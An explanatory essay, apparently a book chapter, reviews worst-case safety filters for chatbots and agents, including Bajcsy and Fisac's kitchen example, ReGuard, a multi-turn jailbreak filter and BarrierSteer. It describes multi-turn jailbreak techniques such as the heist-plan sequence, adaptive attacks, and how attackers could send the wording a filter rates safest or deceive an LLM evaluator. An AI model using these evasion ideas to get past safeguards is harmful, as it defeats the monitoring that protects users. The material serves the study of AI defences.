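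Many of the systems for agent payments are still new. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes a draft Ethereum standard with identity checks, spending limits and a way to revoke an agent's authority. Under another draft, the buyer's money stays in escrow until an evaluator approves the work. Its proposers say agents on one platform had already paid each other more than $3 million without escrow or verification, though nobody has audited that figure. The survey rates the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, as the most mature in operation as of early 2026.

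Escrow with an evaluator goes further than the mediator in the barter market, because the evaluator checks what the seller delivered. A mechanic could check a car, but the evaluator of a research summary or a design may well be another language model, which a dishonest seller can try to deceive instead of the buyer.

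## A worst-case safety filter for conversation

Payment software can block a forbidden purchase because the purchase must pass through it, but a chatbot's advice can cause harm where no software is monitoring, such as in a kitchen. Bajcsy and Fisac propose guarding against such harm with the worst-case game from robotics. Before a chatbot sends a reply, a filter would check that the chatbot could still keep the person safe afterwards, whatever that person did within a stated behaviour bound. Their paper contains no working filter, but several teams, including one they supervised, have since built parts of one.

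### A child, a bowl and a microwave

In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food, and the chatbot could tell the child to take a bowl. A filter that looks only for harmful content would allow that reply, but a few messages later the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. To prevent this, the chatbot has to specify a microwave-safe bowl at the start, much as a car has to brake before it reaches stopped traffic.

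Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish what people prefer from what they need. Preferences go into the score that the chatbot tries to maximise. Critical needs, such as not being injured or financially ruined, are constraints that have to hold at all times. The game has four parts:

1. The AI's internal state z encodes the conversation so far. The chatbot can't see the kitchen or read the child's mind, so z has to stand for every kitchen and every state of mind that fits the conversation.
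2. The human's actions are messages, but also things done away from the chat, such as switching on a microwave. The behaviour bound D(z) contains the actions that the designers allow for in state z.
3. The inferred failure set contains every state in which the AI judges that harm may have occurred.
4. A virtual adversary plays the human and picks whichever actions in D(z) bring the conversation closest to failure.

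The value function V is the same as the one for robots, except that the AI's internal state replaces positions and speeds. The bound depends on z, which changes with every message, so the adversary can use early messages to seem harmless, as the person in the Deception Game did. The calculation accounts for this.

The filter has the usual three parts: a fallback policy, a monitor and an intervention rule. In the kitchen, the fallback policy might tell the child to wait for an adult. If a reply fails the monitor's check, the intervention rule can send that fallback or make a small correction, such as adding "microwave-safe".

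### The theorem and its conditions

Bajcsy and Fisac state a theorem about any filter of this kind. If the monitor rates the starting state as safe under the fallback policy, the AI's state never enters the inferred failure set, whatever replies the chatbot proposes and whatever the person does inside D(z). This guarantee holds even with a poor fallback, but the filter then has to intervene more often.

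The guarantee depends on these conditions:

- The conversation starts in a state from which the fallback works. If the metal bowl is already in a running microwave, it may be too late.
- The monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will succeed.
- The AI's model of how its own state will change is accurate.
- The filter checks every reply, and nobody can remove or alter it.
- The person stays inside D(z).

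Even then, the theorem covers only harm that the AI can recognise. If a child says that a metal bowl is plastic and the AI rules out the possibility that the child is wrong, the AI's state can stay outside the inferred failure set while the bowl sparks.

The equation that Bajcsy and Fisac give for computing V also doesn't fully match the theorem. It takes the worst case over the person's actions but averages over what the AI observes next. Suppose the value after a reply has a 90% chance of being 1 and a 10% chance of being −2. The average is 0.7, so the monitor approves the reply, although one conversation in ten will then be heading for failure. Taking the worst case over observations too would fix the mismatch, but it would make the monitor more cautious.

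Bajcsy and Fisac expect a real filter to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, because it would consist of learned parts. They warn that even strong assurances leave room for very rare disasters.

### A guardrail that takes over

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a filter called ReGuard from a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. The model learned by trial and error in a simulator, where it estimated for each action a

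Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min{ ℓ(s′), max Q(z′, a′) }

Here s′ is the real situation after the action, z′ is the AI's new internal state, ℓ(s′) is the safety margin, and γ is 0.99. Roughly, Q is the smallest margin that will occur if ReGuard takes control after action a. A negative Q means failure is coming. The same network therefore serves as both the monitor and the fallback, which picks the action with the highest Q.

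The formula has no minimum over human actions. ReGuard's training leaves out the virtual adversary, the part of the proposal meant to protect against other people. Pandya and colleagues mention a worst-case version only in a footnote about the AI's uncertainty.

In their main test, a model read a text description of a car's position and steered it past two round obstacles.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Failed |
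|---|---|---|
| Reference controller that knows the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Same small model, trained on another model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came close to the reference controller, but its monitor flagged only 56% of the actions after which ReGuard's own fallback failed. The theorem's condition on the monitor therefore didn't hold, even with no other driver on the road.

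ReGuard also made weaker driving models more useful. The researchers compared it with a version of LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, that they had trained for this task. The classifier ended a run when it detected danger, so it had the lowest failure rate, but the cars reached the goal no more often than without it. ReGuard steered the cars around the danger, so they reached the goal more often. Ending the simulation also makes the classifier look safer than it would be in a real car, which can't stop instantly.

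In a shopping task, the agent could remove up to five items from a cart to bring the total under $50. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, and the untrained small model succeeded with five, but eight carts are too few to support strong conclusions.

The third task comes closest to conversation. ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by a fixed language model. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so the task tested whether it could persuade the driver. Its advice cut the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4% with an ordinary driver, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% with one who ignored advice that didn't sound urgent. The second driver was hard to convince, but neither driver was trying to crash.

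Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that ReGuard has no formal guarantee, needs a reliable simulator, and uses a definition of failure fixed in training. They point to statistical methods that could add a guarantee afterwards. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) addresses the fixed definition with a single robot filter that accepts new constraints as instructions in words while it operates.

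### Blocking the person's message

A **jailbreak** is an attempt to make a model give help that it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. Some attackers spread the request over several innocent-looking messages. In one example, the attacker asks why heist films are appealing, then how the characters plan, and finally asks for a heist plan.

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, built a filter for such conversations. A small network keeps a running state x of the conversation. A predictor h(x, u) then estimates the chance that message u will draw an unsafe reply, minus the chance of the likeliest safe rating. The state is safe if

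max over u in D of h(x, u) + η < 0

where η is an extra margin. The theorem that goes with this covers only messages in D, which Hu and colleagues define as all "reasonable" queries in the context. Nobody can list those, so the training treats recorded attack messages as the worst ones. In use, the filter doesn't search for the worst message either. It scores the message it has just received, and blocks it if h + η is zero or more.

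A robot's safety filter corrects the robot's action because it can't control the human's. A conversational filter instead rejects the human's message, and the human can reword it and try again.

The training conversations came from running four attack methods on GPT-3.5-turbo, and GPT-4o rated how harmful each reply was. The table shows how often three of those methods succeeded against newer models in tests with 200 harmful goals, and how often the models refused harmless questions.

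| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 35.0% | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5 with filter | 4.0% | 15.0% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0% | 37.0% | 25.0% | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with filter | 11.0% | 30.0% | 13.5% | 7.4% |

The filter achieved these reductions even though neither model was used in its training. It also gave some protection against unfamiliar attacks. A version trained without ActorAttack and Opposite-day cut ActorAttack's success rate against Llama-3-8B from 42.5% to 17.5%, and Opposite-day's from 40.5% to 15.0%.

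How much the filter reduces usefulness depends on η. With η at 0.001, GPT-4o's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 87.0% to 62.7% because the filter blocked many of the questions. With η at zero, the score was 85.1%, but Crescendo still succeeded 48.5% of the time, compared with 56.5% without the filter and 26.0% with η at 0.001. The heist conversation suggests why choosing η is hard. The request for a plan scored 0.0002, and a question about a scene in a heist film, which led to an acceptable answer, scored −0.0009. With η at zero, the filter blocks only the request for a plan, but at 0.001 it blocks both. Hu and colleagues recommend 0.0005.

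Their test with an adaptive attacker is weak. For each message, the attacker generated three versions and sent the one the filter rated most dangerous, which raised the success rate from 43.0% to 43.5%. The filter is most likely to block that version, so someone trying to get past it would send the one it rated safest. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes known attack strategies and that stronger attackers could get around it.

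A later outside test was less favourable. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) compared six existing defences, including this filter, against seven multi-turn attacks. The best of the six let through 31.4% of attacks on average, so this filter let through at least that share. The paper's own method let through 14.5%, though the comparison favours it because its training included five of the seven attacks. That method trains the model to write down the best innocent reading and the best hostile reading of a conversation, and to rate how plausible each is before choosing how to answer. The worst-case game, by contrast, ignores how plausible a hostile reading is.

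### Barriers inside the model

Other researchers put the barrier inside the language model, where it can correct a reply while the model is writing it. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, train a classifier b on the model's internal activations, with b positive for safe text. When b turns negative, the method finds the smallest correction that satisfies the same kind of rule as the filters for cars and drones:

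minimise |u − u₀|² subject to ∇b · u + αb ≥ 0

u₀ is the change the model was about to make in its activations, u is the corrected change, and α sets the strength of the correction.

Nine fixed attack methods succeeded less than 2% of the time on average across four models. An adaptive attack did much better against some of the models. It succeeded in 53% of cases against Gemma-2-9B, which had resisted every fixed attack, but in 1.6% against Llama2-7B.

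A stronger correction helps, but the model soon becomes much less useful. These are the results for Qwen2-1.5B:

| Strength α | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless questions refused | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% |
| 0.01 | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| 0.3 | 1.3% | 69.7% | 43.6% |
| 1.0 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% |

Tran and colleagues use 0.01 and say the models remain useful. The results in this table support that, but the same model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. They also note that their guarantee covers the activations rather than the text, and holds only if the classifier has learned the right boundary.

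In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) add a buffer to the filter that keeps the model a set distance from the boundary of toxic text. They tested it in simulations on a small transformer. The buffer should compensate for small errors in the boundary, but it won't help with harmful texts that the classifier places deep inside the safe region, which are the texts an attacker looks for.

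### Who says what counts as harm

Bajcsy and Fisac suggest four sources for the failure set: rules set by society and designers, a model's common sense, direct feedback from users (such as a mention of an allergy), and needs the AI infers from someone's behavior. As anecdotal evidence for the common-sense source, they showed GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot told a child home alone how to make popcorn. When they asked whether the user might have been harmed, GPT-4 answered that the bowl might not be microwave-safe and that steam could build up under the plate covering it.

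That is encouraging, although the question was leading. It also shows that the failure set is hard to define. If the set contains every state in which someone *may* have been harmed, even an ordinary popcorn recipe belongs in it. A narrower set will miss some real injuries, which the theorem doesn't cover.

ReGuard avoids the problem by measuring outcomes, such as a collision or a cart over budget. This works where engineers can build a simulator, which is much harder for a child's kitchen or a user's mental health. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) instead builds a filter from an agent's logs. It bounds the risk of irreversible harm, at a chosen level of confidence, for every agent that uses the filter. This bound is a statistical counterpart to the theorem's claim about any chatbot. The researchers built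 one filter from the logs of a scripted agent and tested it with that agent and three language models. However, if the logs contain only honest customers, the estimated risk presumably applies only among honest customers, whichever agent uses the filter.

### What might a person say or do?

The widest possible bound allows any text and any physical act. A child could then put metal in the microwave whatever the chatbot said, so no state would be safe and the theorem would never apply. Even the reply "take a microwave-safe bowl" would fail the check. Bajcsy and Fisac's example works only because its bound excludes children who ignore what they are told. The table applies four possible bounds to three replies.

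| What the child might do | "Take a bowl" | "Take a microwave-safe bowl" | "Have an apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that metal is dangerous | safe | safe | safe |
| Follows instructions, knows nothing about metal | unsafe | safe | safe |
| Overlooks details | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| Anything at all | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

The choice of row largely determines the chatbot's reply. Designers could make the last row less absurd by counting only harm that the chatbot contributed to, much as the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules for cars assign blame, but they would then have to decide what counts as a contribution.

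Jailbreaks are different because the failure is the chatbot's own reply. Refusing everything is always safe, so the safe set isn't empty. But under the widest bound, the filter would also have to withhold any fact, including most of chemistry, that some conceivable person could combine with other facts to do harm.

Designers can't instead drop unlikely behaviour, as the driving monitor from Tian and colleagues did, because nearly every message is unlikely. If a message has 20 words and a model gives each a probability of 0.2, the whole message has a probability of about 1 in 100 trillion. A threshold like theirs would exclude nearly all messages, including friendly ones. Designers would first have to group messages by meaning, and an attacker could look for wordings that end up in the wrong group.

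As a partial answer, Bajcsy and Fisac suggest having a language model play many different users, including antagonistic ones, to find out what people might say. The filter needs only the set of plausible actions, not their probabilities, so it can allow for people who rarely appear in the training data. They expect the assurances to become stronger as the models improve. This seems right for confused or careless users but is less convincing for hostile ones, since attackers get better models too, and strong models may refuse to play a criminal, as in the bank-fraud tests.

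To avoid over-caution, the filter is meant to leave the chatbot alone until the last moment when the fallback still works. This helps a great deal when the safe set is large, but under a very wide bound, that moment may come before the chatbot's first reply.

They accept that nobody yet knows how to make a learned model of people pessimistic enough but not too pessimistic, and they expect that standards and regulators will be needed. A single bound is unlikely to work for all chatbots. A homework helper for ten-year-olds has to allow for users who don't know that metal sparks in a microwave, while an assistant for electricians can reasonably assume its users know this, as long as they really are electricians.
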